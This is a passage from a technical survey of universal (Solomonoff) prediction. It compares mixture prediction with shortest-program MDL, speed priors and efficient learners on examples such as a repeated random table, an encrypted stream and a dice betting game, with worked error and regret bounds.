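### Accuracy at a given step

Statistics has a stronger kind of guarantee for repeated independent trials. If we estimate the bias of a coin by the share of heads in n tosses, the typical error is at most 1/(2√n), which is 0.05 after 100 tosses and 0.005 after 10,000. We can therefore judge the estimate's accuracy from n alone. Chernov and colleagues contrast this rate with M, for which no useful guarantee of this kind is possible.

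The guarantee for the coin works because every toss gives information about the same unknown number. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* states a similar result for a mixture over coins with computable biases: if the true bias has complexity K, the expected squared error at step n is at most a constant times K/n. But M also includes environments in which the first l observations give no information about what comes next. For any large n, one of these environments switches at step n, and its complexity is only about K(n), which is never much more than log₂ n. A guarantee that depends on n alone therefore fails. One that also depends on K(μ) could apply only after M's last large error in every environment of that complexity, and by the argument above no computable function gives that time.

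The same paper derives a weak limit for single steps. Let k be the length of the shortest program whose output begins with the first n symbols. M's probability for a wrong symbol at step n is at most about 2^(2k − K(n)). For the sequence of all zeros, k is a small constant and the limit is informative. For a sequence with k = 500, the limit falls below 1 only when K(n) exceeds 1,000, which requires n above about 10^295. At the moment of a late switch, k and K(n) are about equal, so the limit is far above 1 and uninformative.

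We can still bound the chance that M errs at a randomly chosen step. If M makes at most 500 mistakes in total, that chance is at most 0.05 percent for a step drawn from the first million. This is enough for someone who uses every forecast and cares about the total number of mistakes, but it doesn't help someone who has to rely on one particular forecast, because the environment may change at exactly that step.

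### Predicting with only the shortest program

Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the best explanation is the one that describes the data most briefly. The simplest version of MDL is to find the shortest program that prints the record so far and predict whatever that program prints next. *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2005) compares this rule with M.

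Like M, the shortest-program rule makes finitely many mistakes on a deterministic sequence, but the guaranteed limit rises from K(μ) to about 2^K(μ). Each wrong guess may eliminate only the chosen program, and there are at most 2^K(μ) self-delimiting programs of K(μ) bits or fewer. A wrong guess by M, by contrast, eliminates at least half of the total weight.

Hutter constructs a universal machine on which this happens. For a chosen length s, the program made of s zeros prints 0 forever. The program made of s ones passes control to an ordinary universal machine, which makes the new machine universal too. Each of the remaining strings of s bits encodes a number t and prints t − 1 zeros followed by a 1. If the true sequence is all zeros, then at each step up to 2^s − 2, some program of s bits prints a 1 next, and others of the same length print a 0. The shortest programs are therefore tied,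 and if the shortest-program rule breaks every tie in favour of 1, it makes 2^s − 2 mistakes.

For s = 3, leaving aside the programs that run on the ordinary machine, the steps are as follows.

| Step | 3-bit programs that agree with the record | Of these, print 1 next | M's probability of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
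| 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |

The shortest-program rule can be wrong at all six steps. M predicts 0 at the first five and can be wrong only at the sixth, where it also has a tie because it gives 0 and 1 equal probability. M's probabilities for a 1 add up to 1.6 over the six steps, and for larger s the sum is about s ln 2. With s = 64, the shortest-program rule can make 2^64 − 2 mistakes, about 18 billion billion, on a sequence of all zeros, while M's probabilities for a 1 add up to about 44.

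Ties account for all but at most K(μ) of the mistakes. If the rule chooses a program that is strictly shorter than every program for the true continuation, and this program turns out wrong, the shortest program that agrees with the record becomes at least one bit longer, which can happen at most K(μ) times. Breaking ties by a coin toss between the two bits would only halve the number of mistakes on Hutter's machine. Choosing at random among the tied programs would reduce the expected number to about s ln 2, because at each step only one of many programs prints a 1. But this works by counting how many programs predict each bit, as M does, and the shortest-program rule was supposed to make that unnecessary.

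The practical importance of this is less clear. Hutter also proves that on any fixed machine, the number of errors is at most the cube of the sequence's complexity times a constant that depends on the machine. This constant is enormous for the machine above, even though that machine can run any program of the ordinary machine if a 64-bit prefix is added. Hutter does not suggest that the rule fails on sequences that occur in practice, and mild further assumptions about the environment may be enough to show that it works well.

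When the sequence is noisy, the rule has a further problem that no tie-breaking method can solve. One way to get probabilities from the rule is to give each continuation a weight of 2 to the minus the length of its shortest program, then rescale the weights to sum to 1. Because the lengths are whole numbers, the probability of a 1 can only be a value such as 1/5, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 4/5. If the true probability is 5/12, the forecast is off by at least 1/12 at every step, whereas M's forecasts converge to 5/12 with probability 1.

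## A random table and an encrypted stream: what unlimited computation replaces

Two sequences without noise can look equally random even though a predictor must see far more of one than the other before it can work out the rest. One source stores a table of a million random bits and emits the whole table repeatedly. The other uses a cipher, a procedure that scrambles numbers under a secret key. It encrypts 1, 2, 3 and so on, and emits the results as one stream of bits. Some software produces its random numbers this way, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the programming library JAX as an example. The key has 128 random bits, and we assume nobody can break the cipher much faster than by trying all the keys.

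Ordinary statistical tests find no difference between the two over the first million bits, but their complexities differ greatly. A program for the repeated table has to contain the table, so K(μ) is about a million bits. A program for the encrypted stream needs only the procedure and the 128-bit key. If the procedure takes 2,000 bits to write down, K(μ) is 2,128 bits.

### The table

On the first pass through the table, no predictor does better than guessing, even with a halting oracle, because the next bit doesn't follow from the earlier bits. The chance of predicting more than 502,500 of the million bits correctly is below one in a million.

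The second pass is different because M's mixture includes the explanation "a million coin tosses, then copy them forever". Its program contains only the number one million and an instruction to copy, not the table, so 60 bits may be enough. During the first pass it gives every bit a probability of one half, just as the fair coin does. From the second pass on, it gives the right bit probability 1, so its weight relative to the fair coin's doubles with each bit. If the coin's program takes 20 bits, the two weights are equal after 40 bits of the second pass, and after 50 the copying explanation's weight is about a thousand times larger.

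An ordinary computer can do nearly as well. A simple program can search the record for an earlier copy of the last 40 bits and predict the bit that followed it. There are about a million places to look, and 40 random bits match at each with probability 2^(−40), so the chance of a false match is about one in a million. Legg notes in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that a single simple predictor learns every repeated string, however long and random it is.

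### The encrypted stream

For the encrypted stream, the mixture contains one program for each of the 2^128 keys. Each has weight 2^(−2128), and together they have weight 2^(−2000). Every bit of the stream rules out about half of the keys that still fit, so at first the keys as a group lose weight as fast as the fair coin. After about 128 bits, only the right key is left, and it gains on the coin as the program for π did. After n symbols, the ratio of the right key's weight to the coin's is

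2^(−2128) / 2^(−20−n) = 2^(n − 2108).

The two have equal weight at 2,108 symbols, and ten symbols later the cipher outweighs the other by a thousand to one. M therefore starts predicting the stream accurately after roughly K(μ) symbols. Until then its forecasts should stay close to 50/50, so about half its guesses are wrong, well within the limit of K(μ) mistakes.

| | Repeated table | Encrypted stream |
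|---|---|---|
| K(μ) | about 1,000,000 bits | 2,128 bits |
| Symbols before M is nearly certain | about 1,000,050 | about 2,120 |
| M's wrong guesses in total | about 500,000 | about 1,050 |
| An efficient learner's wrong guesses in the second million symbols | a few dozen | about 500,000 |

The first 128 bits or so determine the key if the predictor is given the cipher. M is not given the cipher, and it needs the other 2,000 symbols to identify it. A predictor with the cipher built in could identify the key after about 150 symbols, when the chance that a wrong key also fits is less than one in a million. It would not need a halting oracle either, because there are only finitely many keys to try. But there are about 3.4 × 10^38 of them, and a computer that tested a billion billion keys per second would take about ten trillion years to try them all.

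The encrypted stream's procedure and key are facts about its source. The source could have used others, and calculation alone can't reveal which ones it uses, so the predictor has to observe about 2,128 bits of evidence. All later symbols follow from the procedure and key, so a predictor with enough computing power can work them out without seeing them. In the repeated table, each of the million bits is a separate fact, and only the repetitions follow from what came before. Even a predictor with unlimited computation therefore has to observe the whole table once.

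### Why efficient learners fail on the stream

A learner that can't work out a consequence of what it knows has to wait to observe it, as it would any new fact. Theorists call an algorithm efficient, or polynomial-time, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, here the key length. Trying every key is not efficient, because each additional key bit doubles the work.

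A pseudorandom generator is an efficient program that stretches a short random key into a long stream that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses, except with a negligible advantage. Finzi and colleagues cite a 1982 theorem of Andrew Yao that a stream has this property exactly when no efficient predictor can guess the next bit noticeably more than half the time. One direction is easy to show. Suppose an efficient learner predicted 51 percent of the bits correctly. Over 100,000 bits it would be right about 51,000 times, whereas on coin tosses its score would almost always be within 500 of 50,000. Counting its correct predictions would therefore be an efficient test that distinguishes the stream from coin tosses.

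A related definition compares a cipher directly with a random table. A pseudorandom function family is a set of functions, one per key, that no efficient observer can distinguish from a random table of answers. *Samplability makes learning easier* (2025) credits Leslie Valiant with observing that such functions are hard to learn by definition. Valiant made this observation in the 1984 paper that introduced PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. In this model, a learner sees correctly labeled inputs and must, with high probability, find a rule that is rarely wrong on new inputs from the same distribution.

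The encrypted stream is hard to predict even with enough data. Suppose the learner knows the cipher and sees the stream's bits at randomly chosen positions. A key whose predictions are wrong at more than 1 percent of positions fits m such examples with probability at most 0.99^m. There are 2^128 keys, so 9,333 examples are enough to be 99 percent sure that no such key still fits. This is a case of a general theorem in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*: the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the length of the rule's description. The learner must still find a rule that fits the examples, and the theorem does not limit how long that search may take.

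Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994), extended this kind of hardness to much simpler rules. They explain the idea with two people, Alice and Bob, who want to exchange messages while Eve listens. Alice and Bob could meet beforehand and write down a long table of random bits. Bob then flips the message bits only where the table has a 1. Eve hears perfectly random bits, so no amount of computing would help her. Alternatively, Alice can publish a program for a function that is easy to compute but hard to invert without a secret only she has. Bob applies the function to his message, and Alice inverts it.

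In the second scheme, Eve can produce as many training examples as she likes. She picks a message, encrypts it with the public program, and gets a ciphertext with its correct decryption. Alice's decryption method, with its secret, is a short rule that fits all these examples. If Eve could efficiently learn such rules from examples, she could read Bob's messages.

Kearns and Valiant apply this to RSA, a system whose public key includes the product N of two large primes. The ciphertext of a number x is the remainder of x^e after division by N, where e is also public. By an earlier theorem, anyone who can efficiently predict the last bit of x from the ciphertext, even slightly better than by guessing, can also recover all of x. In the learning task, each example gives the ciphertext and its repeated squares, which Eve could compute for herself, and the learner must predict the last bit of x.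 Decryption then only requires multiplying the right ones together, which a fairly small Boolean formula can do. An efficient learner for Boolean formulas would therefore break RSA, even if its rules were only slightly better than guessing. The same holds for finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states, and for a simplified type of neural network. The learner may state its rule in any form that can be applied efficiently.

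All this, except the result for M, depends on unproved assumptions. Kearns and Valiant assume that inverting RSA, factoring certain products of two primes, or a related problem about square roots is hard. A large quantum computer could factor such numbers efficiently, so these assumptions can hold only for ordinary computers. More general results assume that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, notes that such average-case assumptions are stronger than P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* notes that nobody knows whether secure cryptography is possible. If it is not, efficient learners could predict the output of every such generator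 at least somewhat better than chance.

How hard a function is to learn can also depend on where the examples come from. *Samplability makes learning easier* constructs functions that, under certain assumptions, are hard to learn in general but easy whenever an efficient process generates the inputs. This doesn't help with the encrypted stream, because the cipher is an efficient process.

### What a computable predictor has to contain

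Suppose we remove the time limit but still require a predictor that an ordinary computer could run. In Legg's definition, a predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. Legg proves that a computable predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least n, up to a constant.

The proof uses the diagonal argument again. For any computable predictor p, the argument constructs a sequence on which p is always wrong. The complexity of this sequence is at most that of p plus a constant c. If p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must have complexity above n, so the complexity of p is above n − c.

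A predictor of about n + 2 log₂ n bits is enough. Legg's construction stores h, the number of programs of at most n bits that print forever. To make a forecast, the predictor runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed enough symbols, then follows one that fits the record. Without h, it could not tell when to stop waiting for programs that have stopped printing. h follows mathematically from how the universal machine works, but a computable predictor has no general way to calculate it and must store it in about n bits, as it would store n bits of fact. A predictor with a halting oracle would not need h, because before each forecast it could ask the oracle which programs will print enough symbols and ignore the rest.

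Neither the repeated table nor the encrypted stream needs such a complex predictor. Legg shows that one short program learns every sequence whose n-th symbol, from some point on, takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. After n symbols, it runs every program of at most n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts with the shortest one that reproduces the symbols seen so far. On the encrypted stream it should find the right program soon after n passes 2,128. Each forecast would then take more than 2^4000 steps, but no oracle. Only sequences that are practically impossible to compute require a complex predictor.

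Legg also proves that, beyond some value of n, no one can prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n. Otherwise a short program could search through all proofs, find one, and print the predictor. That program would need only about log₂ n bits plus a constant, but any such predictor has a complexity of at least about n. Legg puts the threshold at around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of proof system and universal machine.

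### Charging explanations for their running time

M takes no account of how long a program runs, whereas a speed prior gives less weight to slow programs. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study two versions. If a program p has length ℓ(p) and takes t steps to print the string x, its contribution to the probability of x is

- 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t in their own version, S_Kt;
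- 2^(−2ℓ(p)) / t, up to a constant factor, in the version that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, S_Fast.

Under S_Kt, doubling a program's running time reduces its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. The total weight of all strings that take more than t steps to compute is at most 1/t.

This hardly changes how much data the predictor needs for the encrypted stream. Suppose the cipher takes 1,000 steps per symbol. Printing a million symbols then takes a billion steps, or about 2^30, so S_Kt gives the record a probability of at least 2^(−2158). Each wrong guess at least halves this probability, as it does for M, so S_Kt makes at most 2,158 mistakes, compared with at most 2,128 for M. For a trillion symbols, the limit for S_Kt rises to 2,178. In general, Filan and colleagues prove that both speed priors make at most on the order of log n mistakes in the first n symbols of any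 sequence that a polynomial-time program prints.

For random sources whose probabilities one can estimate in polynomial time, they prove a bound for S_Kt only. Let L be the informed predictor's expected loss over n steps, with the loss at each step between 0 and 1. The expected loss of S_Kt exceeds L by at most

2D + 2√(L × D),

where D is the expected log ratio of the true probability to the speed prior's, and grows only in proportion to log n. For M, D never exceeds K(μ) ln 2. The same proof fails for S_Fast because doubling the length in its exponent in effect squares the true probability, and on a noisy source that error can grow in proportion to n. Filan and colleagues suspect that no such bound holds for S_Fast.

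Unlike M, both speed priors are computable. In phase i, the algorithm runs each program p of at most i bits for 2^(i − ℓ(p)) steps. Approximating the probability of a string of n symbols takes time exponential in n for S_Fast and doubly exponential in n for S_Kt. Neither prior is computable in polynomial time. If one were, the diagonal argument would give a polynomial-time sequence that it always predicts wrongly, but it can make only about log n mistakes on such a sequence.

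One of their results is that S_Fast's forecasts take only polynomial time on any sequence that a polynomial-time program prints, and the encrypted stream is such a sequence. This does not contradict the difficulty of breaking ciphers, because the theorem treats the program as fixed and measures time only as a function of the sequence's length. The running time includes a constant factor of 2^(2ℓ(p)), which is 2^4256 here. Cryptographers measure time as a function of the key's length, so for them this factor is what makes the cipher hard to break. A speed prior penalises each explanation for its own running time, but not for the time the predictor spends searching for it. The cipher runs quickly once one has the key, so the speed prior hardly penalises it.

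### Information for an observer with limited time

Finzi and colleagues define information in a way that depends on the observer's computing time. For a random source X and a time limit T, they consider every program that can calculate the probabilities of X's possible outputs within T. They choose the program P that minimises

length of P + expected log₂(1 / P's probability for the output).

At the minimum, the first term is the epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity") of X, which measures the structure that an observer with this time limit can extract. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what remains unpredictable to that observer.

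They prove that, for a polynomial-time observer, n bits from a pseudorandom generator have a time-bounded entropy of almost n and an epiplexity barely more than a constant. The ordinary (Shannon) entropy is only the length of the key, since nothing else about the stream is random. These are the numbers for ten million bits from each source, with the table and the key chosen at random:

| | Shannon entropy | Entropy for an efficient observer | Epiplexity for an efficient observer |
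|---|---|---|---|
| Table, ten passes | 1,000,000 bits | about 1,000,000 bits | small constant |
| Encrypted stream | 128 bits | about 10,000,000 bits | small constant |

With unlimited computation, the encrypted stream contains far less information than the table. For an efficient observer it is ten times as random.

The definition takes into account the length and speed of the best program, but not the computation needed to find it, so it matters that the key is random. If X is one particular stream with a known key, the best program contains the key, and the time-bounded entropy is zero. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) makes a similar point about simulated markets, which can contain a lot of structure for a learner that sees only the price paths, but much less for one that also has the simulator's code.

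A limited observer can learn a great deal from some data that lie between simple patterns and pseudorandom noise. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which a few short rules determine how a grid of cells changes. An unlimited observer can apply the rules, but a limited one does better to learn which shapes recur and how they move, so its model can be longer than the rules. Similarly, the program AlphaZero learned to play board games from their rules and its own games, without human data, and ended up with a very large network. For M, good play follows from the rules. Finzi and colleagues have not yet proved that epiplexity can be large. Assuming one-way functions exist, they show that it grows at least as fast as log n for some sources, but this is far slower than the growth they see in some natural data.

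For limited observers, data can also replace computation. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) consider problems in which any proposed answer can be checked. Brute force always solves these eventually, so past data help only by shortening the search. They prove that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the information that the data share with the solution. For example, if 40 bits of the cipher's key leak, the search becomes 2^40 times faster and takes about ten years instead of ten trillion. The cipher fits their setting because a short stretch of the stream is enough to check a proposed key. The random table does not, because a guess about a bit can't be checked until that bit appears.

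## Dice thrown by a hidden rule: what noise costs

When outcomes are noisy, even the right rule can't fully predict them, so each outcome gives less evidence about which rule is right. Hutter gives the example of a game in which a dealer has two dice, one with two black and four white faces and the other with four black and two white. In each round the dealer picks a die by a fixed computable rule that the players don't know, such as "use the first die whenever the matching digit of π is a 7". A player pays 3 dollars to bet on a colour and gets 5 dollars back if the throw shows that colour.

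The informed predictor always knows which die is in use. It bets on that die's more common colour, wins two thirds of the time, and makes an average profit of 5 × 2/3 − 3 = 1/3 dollar per round. A player who guesses blindly wins half the time and loses an average of 50 cents per round.

Even the informed predictor would lose an average of 22 cents per round if it picked each colour at random with that colour's true probability, because it would win only 5/9 of the time. Hutter shows that such random guessing can at most double the number of mistakes, but here the extra mistakes turn a profit into a loss. We therefore assume that M always bets on the colour to which it gives the higher probability.

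### How many extra mistakes M makes

The regret is the expected number of mistakes M makes beyond those of the informed predictor. Let E be the informed predictor's expected number of mistakes in the first n rounds, and S the total expected squared error of M's forecasts over the same rounds. Solomonoff's theorem limits S to K(μ) ln 2. Hutter's bound is

regret ≤ S + √(4ES + S²) ≤ 2S + 2√(E × S).

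For a 100-bit rule, S is at most 69.3. After 10,000 rounds, the informed predictor has made about 3,333 mistakes, and M has made at most about 1,100 more. After a million rounds, the informed predictor has made 333,333 mistakes, and M at most about 9,750 more. The bound on the regret grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the regret per round goes to zero.

The proof starts with a single round. If both predictors bet on the same colour, they are equally likely to be wrong. Suppose they bet on different colours, and the informed predictor's colour is more probable by x. M gives the other colour at least as much probability, so its squared error is smallest when it gives both colours the same probability. Each probability is then off by x/2, and the two squared errors add up to x²/2.

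Now add up the rounds. Let Q be the expected number of rounds in which the bets differ. The regret is the expected sum of x over these rounds, and the expected sum of x² is at most 2S. For a given sum of squares, a sum is largest when all its terms are equal, so the regret is at most √(2QS). Whenever the two predictors name different colours, at least one of them is wrong. Q is therefore at most the number of mistakes they make together, which is 2E + regret. This gives

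regret² ≤ 2S × (2E + regret),

and solving the quadratic gives the bound.

One consequence is that M makes finitely many mistakes whenever the informed predictor does, even if the source is noisy.

### Losses other than mistakes

Some mistakes are worse than others. In one of Hutter's examples, taking an umbrella brings a loss of 0.1 if the day is sunny and 0.3 if it rains, while wearing sunglasses brings a loss of 0 in the sun and 1 in the rain. The umbrella has the lower expected loss when the probability of rain exceeds one eighth.

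Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, proves a bound for any loss between 0 and 1, as long as the actions don't influence what happens next. If M always takes the action with the lowest expected loss under its own forecast, the limit has the same form as the one given earlier for the speed prior S_Kt:

extra loss ≤ 2D + 2√(L × D).

L is again the informed predictor's expected total loss. Here D is the total relative entropy between the true probabilities and M's, and it is at most K(μ) ln 2.

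The total squared error S can't replace D here. Suppose it never rains, carrying an umbrella gives a loss of 0.1 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one, and getting wet gives a loss of 1. A mixture gives equal weight to the truth and to a hypothesis that puts the chance of rain at 0.2, so on the first day it forecasts rain with probability 0.1. Under this forecast, the expected loss is 0.1 without the umbrella and 0.09 with it. The mixture predictor therefore takes the umbrella and loses 0.1, while the informed predictor loses nothing. The squared error is 0.02, so a limit of 2S would be 0.04, which is below the actual loss. The relative entropy is 0.105, so the limit of 2D is 0.21.

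Neri Merhav and Meir Feder had earlier proved a limit of √(2nD), which grows with n even if the informed predictor loses nothing, while Hutter's limit stays finite in that case. Under log loss, the extra loss is exactly D and never exceeds K(μ) ln 2, however noisy the source is. The square-root term appears only when the predictor has to turn a forecast into a choice, because a small error in a probability near the threshold can change the choice.

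The informed predictor has the lowest expected loss of all predictors, so these bounds also limit how far any other predictor can beat M. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves a related result for a version of Solomonoff induction that can use all the information available at the start. Another predictor can beat this version only to the extent that that predictor's code already contains further information about the data. In the dice game, for example, that code might include the dealer's rule.

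### In what sense the bound is tight

Hutter constructs a case in which the bound on mistakes holds with equality. Each source has a list of n favoured bits, one per round, and produces the favoured bit with probability 60 percent. There is one source for every possible list, and all sources have equal weight. The outcome of one round gives no information about the favoured bit in the next, so the mixture always assigns each bit a probability of one half.

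Take n = 1,000, and suppose the mixture breaks its ties by always guessing 0, while the favoured bits are all 1s. The informed predictor makes 400 mistakes on average and the mixture 600, so the regret is 200. Each probability is off by 0.1 in every round, so S = 1,000 × 0.02 = 20, and the bound is

20 + √(4 × 400 × 20 + 20²) = 200.

Another predictor could at best halve this regret. Every predictor makes an average of 500 mistakes across all the sources, so its regret is at least 100 on some source. Hutter did not know whether the remaining factor of two could be removed.

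The bound is therefore tight in terms of S, but it can be very loose in terms of program length. In this example the weight of the true source is 2^(−1000), which guarantees only that S is at most 693. With S = 693, the bound allows about 1,950 extra mistakes, more than there are rounds.

### When M starts to make money

A wrong bet leaves the player 5 dollars worse off than a right one, so M's expected total profit after n rounds is n/3 − 5 × regret. It is positive if the regret is below n/15. The informed predictor makes E = n/3 mistakes. Putting E = n/3 and a regret of n/15 into the quadratic inequality gives

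n²/225 ≤ 2S × (2n/3 + n/15), or n ≤ 330 S.

Once n exceeds 330 S, the regret must therefore be below n/15, and M's expected profit is positive. Since S is at most K(μ) ln 2, this takes at most 330 ln 2 × K(μ) rounds. Hutter also gives a simpler formula for any game of this kind:

(2 × range of profits / informed predictor's average profit)² × K(μ) ln 2.

With a range of 5 dollars and an average profit of 1/3 dollar, the first factor is 900. For a 100-bit rule, the two limits are about 22,900 and 62,400 rounds.

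Hutter attributes these large factors to the difficulty of detecting a weak signal in noise. A single round brings a profit of 2 dollars or a loss of 3, while the informed predictor's average profit is only 1/3 dollar per round. The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so detecting a signal of size p in noise of size R takes on the order of (R/p)² repetitions. Here R = 5 and p = 1/3, which gives 15² = 225. If each bit of the rule has to be repeated this often, the time needed is proportional to 225 × K(μ), which agrees with the simpler formula up to a constant.

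Hutter says the weakest part of this explanation is that it treats the average profit as the signal. The doubt is justified, because the throws don't depend on the stakes. If the dealer raised the stake to 3.17 dollars, the informed predictor's profit would halve and the factor of 330 would rise to about 1,260. M would still learn the rule just as fast from the same throws, but it would take longer to win back what it lost while learning.

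### How much evidence a throw gives

To estimate how long the learning itself takes, we can compare the true source μ with a rival explanation ν. M's starting weights favour the simpler one by a factor of 2 to the power of the difference in their program lengths. Each observation then multiplies the ratio of the weights by the ratio of the probabilities that μ and ν gave to it. On average, this adds the relative entropy between their forecasts to the logarithm of the ratio. The truth therefore catches up with its rival after roughly

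(K(μ) − K(ν)) / (evidence per observation in bits)

observations.

Suppose the dealer's rule uses both dice equally often, in an order that looks random to anyone who doesn't know it. The natural rival is a fair coin. Whenever the more common colour of the die appears, the weight of the true rule rises by a factor of 4/3 relative to the coin's, a gain of 0.415 bits. When the other colour appears, it falls by a factor of 2/3, a loss of 0.585 bits. The average is

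2/3 × 0.415 − 1/3 × 0.585 ≈ 0.082 bits per throw.

If the rule takes 100 bits more to describe than the coin, the two become equally probable after about 1,200 throws. Random variation can easily shift this by 200 throws in either direction. After another 120 throws or so, the rule is a thousand times more probable than the coin.

The table shows how the number of observations depends on the noise when the rival is a fair coin and the rule is 100 bits longer.

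| Chance that the rule's preferred symbol appears | Evidence per observation | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 100 |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 190 |
| 67% (the dice) | 0.082 bits | 1,200 |
| 55% | 0.0072 bits | 14,000 |
| 51% | 0.00029 bits | 350,000 |

When probabilities are near 50 percent, halving the strength of a signal roughly quadruples the number of observations needed. More computing can't reduce these numbers, because M already uses all the evidence in each observation.

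The estimate also depends on choosing the right rival. If the dealer uses the first die only when a digit of π is a 7, the second die is in use nine tenths of the time, and about 63 percent of all throws are black. A coin with this bias fits the throws much better than a fair one. Against this rival, each throw gives only 0.03 bits of evidence, so 100 bits take about 3,400 throws. But M would make money long before then, because always betting on black brings in 17 cents per round.

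Chance can also mislead a predictor for a while. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) uses an example with only two hypotheses, a fair coin and a source that always prints 1. The coin begins with ten 1s in one of every 1,024 sequences on average. When it does, a mixture that started with equal weights on the two hypotheses assigns a probability of only 1/2,050 to a 0 on the next toss.

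### Why the guarantee is so much larger

The estimate of 1,200 throws is about a nineteenth of the guaranteed 22,900. One reason is that the two numbers measure different things. If M's bets are no better than chance for the first 1,200 rounds, it loses about 600 dollars. Winning this back at 1/3 dollar per round takes another 1,800 rounds, so M breaks even after about 3,100.

The other reason is that the general bound has to cover sources such as the one with the 60 percent bits, where a small forecast error can cause a wrong guess. In the dice game the true probability of black is always 1/3 or 2/3, so M bets on the wrong colour only if its forecast is off by at least 1/6. Hutter shows that the regret stays finite for all time whenever the true probabilities stay at least a fixed distance from one half.

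Relative entropy gives a good limit on M's extra mistakes with the dice. When M bets on the less likely colour, it has given the more likely one a probability of at most 1/2 instead of 2/3, so the relative entropy in that round is at least 0.082 bits. The expected total over all rounds is at most K(μ) bits. For a 100-bit rule, M therefore bets on the less likely colour in at most about 1,220 rounds on average, however long the game lasts. Each of these bets raises the chance of a mistake from 1/3 to 2/3, so the regret never exceeds about 410 mistakes. These cost at most 2,040 dollars, which the informed predictor earns in about 6,100 rounds on average.

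| For a 100-bit rule | Rounds |
|---|---|
| The rule outweighs a fair coin (estimate) | 1,200 |
| M breaks even (estimate) | 3,100 |
| M is in profit, given that the odds are always 2 to 1 | at most 6,100 |
| M is in profit, by the general regret bound | at most 22,900 |
| M is in profit, by the simpler formula | at most 62,400 |

The remaining factor of two between 3,100 and 6,100 comes from the possibility that M's early bets are worse than chance.

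### A coin of unknown bias

So far the hidden rule has been one item in a list. In statistics the unknown is often a number that can take any value in a range, such as a coin's probability of heads, θ. Bayesians usually give θ a smooth prior, which spreads its weight over all values between 0 and 1. No single value then has positive weight, so the dominance inequality doesn't apply directly.

Values close to θ can take its place, because after n tosses a forecaster can't distinguish θ from values within about 1/√n of it. Together these values have a weight w of about 1/√n, so the limit ln(1/w) is the ½ ln n plus a constant given earlier. In other words, the forecaster has to learn θ to about ½ log₂ n binary digits, and a hundred times as much data raises the limit by 3.3 bits.

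With equal weight on all values of θ, the total relative entropy after many tosses is close to

½ ln( n / (2πe × θ(1 − θ)) ).

For a die with two black faces, θ is 1/3, and learning it takes 5.7 bits over 10,000 throws and 9.0 bits over a million. If M were given the dealer's rule but not how the two dice were coloured, learning both probabilities would take about 10 bits over 10,000 throws, far less than the 100 bits for the rule.

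With k unknown numbers, the total extra error grows like k/2 × ln n. *Sharp Minimax Regret for Infinite-Memory Logistic Prediction* (2026) shows that for a family of logistic models, which turn a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, no predictor can get the factor below one half in the worst case.

If some program computes θ, M's total relative entropy stays below K(μ) ln 2 for all n. The smooth prior is still not worse at every n. If the bias has 30 random decimal digits, K(μ) is a little over 100 bits. The smooth prior's total relative entropy, ½ log₂ n bits, reaches 100 bits only after about 10^60 tosses.

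M benefits from both. With a uniform prior over θ, the predicted probability of heads after n tosses is (heads so far + 1)/(n + 2), which is known as Laplace's rule. A short program can compute this rule, so the mixture includes it. M's total error after a million tosses is therefore at most about 10 bits plus the length of that program. Most of the 100 bits in K(μ) describe digits of θ that have not yet affected the data.

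### When only some of the symbols follow a rule

The regret bounds assume a program generates the whole sequence, including the parts nobody needs to predict. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of sorting film files into black-and-white and colour. The sorting rule is simple, but a program that generates realistic films would be enormous, and its length counts toward K(μ).

By the theorem mentioned earlier, M still learns to predict the bits that an exact rule fixes. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) expresses such a rule as a computable function f that takes the sequence so far and either outputs the correct next bit or makes no prediction.

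The proof bounds the total weight of the programs that break the pattern. Suppose a program prints the true sequence up to some position and then a bit that contradicts f. Since f is computable, we can detect the contradiction and stop there, so the program needs no other end marker and becomes a self-delimiting program for a finite string x. Together, all such programs weigh at most about 2^(−K(x)). By a theorem of Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky, this becomes negligible compared with M(x) as x grows along any infinite sequence, so the wrong bit's share of the total weight goes to zero.

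Lattimore and colleagues show that the theorem needs the rescaled M by constructing a sequence in which every bit appears twice in a row and the bits in odd positions repeatedly lead M to give a high probability to the output ending. Without rescaling, M's probability for the second bit of each pair doesn't converge to 1, though it stays above some fixed positive number.

The proof also requires f to return an output at every point, even if that output is "no prediction". Suppose the i-th bit of a sequence is 1 if the i-th program halts and 0 otherwise. A procedure that runs the i-th program and predicts 1 once it halts is never wrong, but it runs forever whenever the bit is 0. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that M can fail to learn patterns of this kind.

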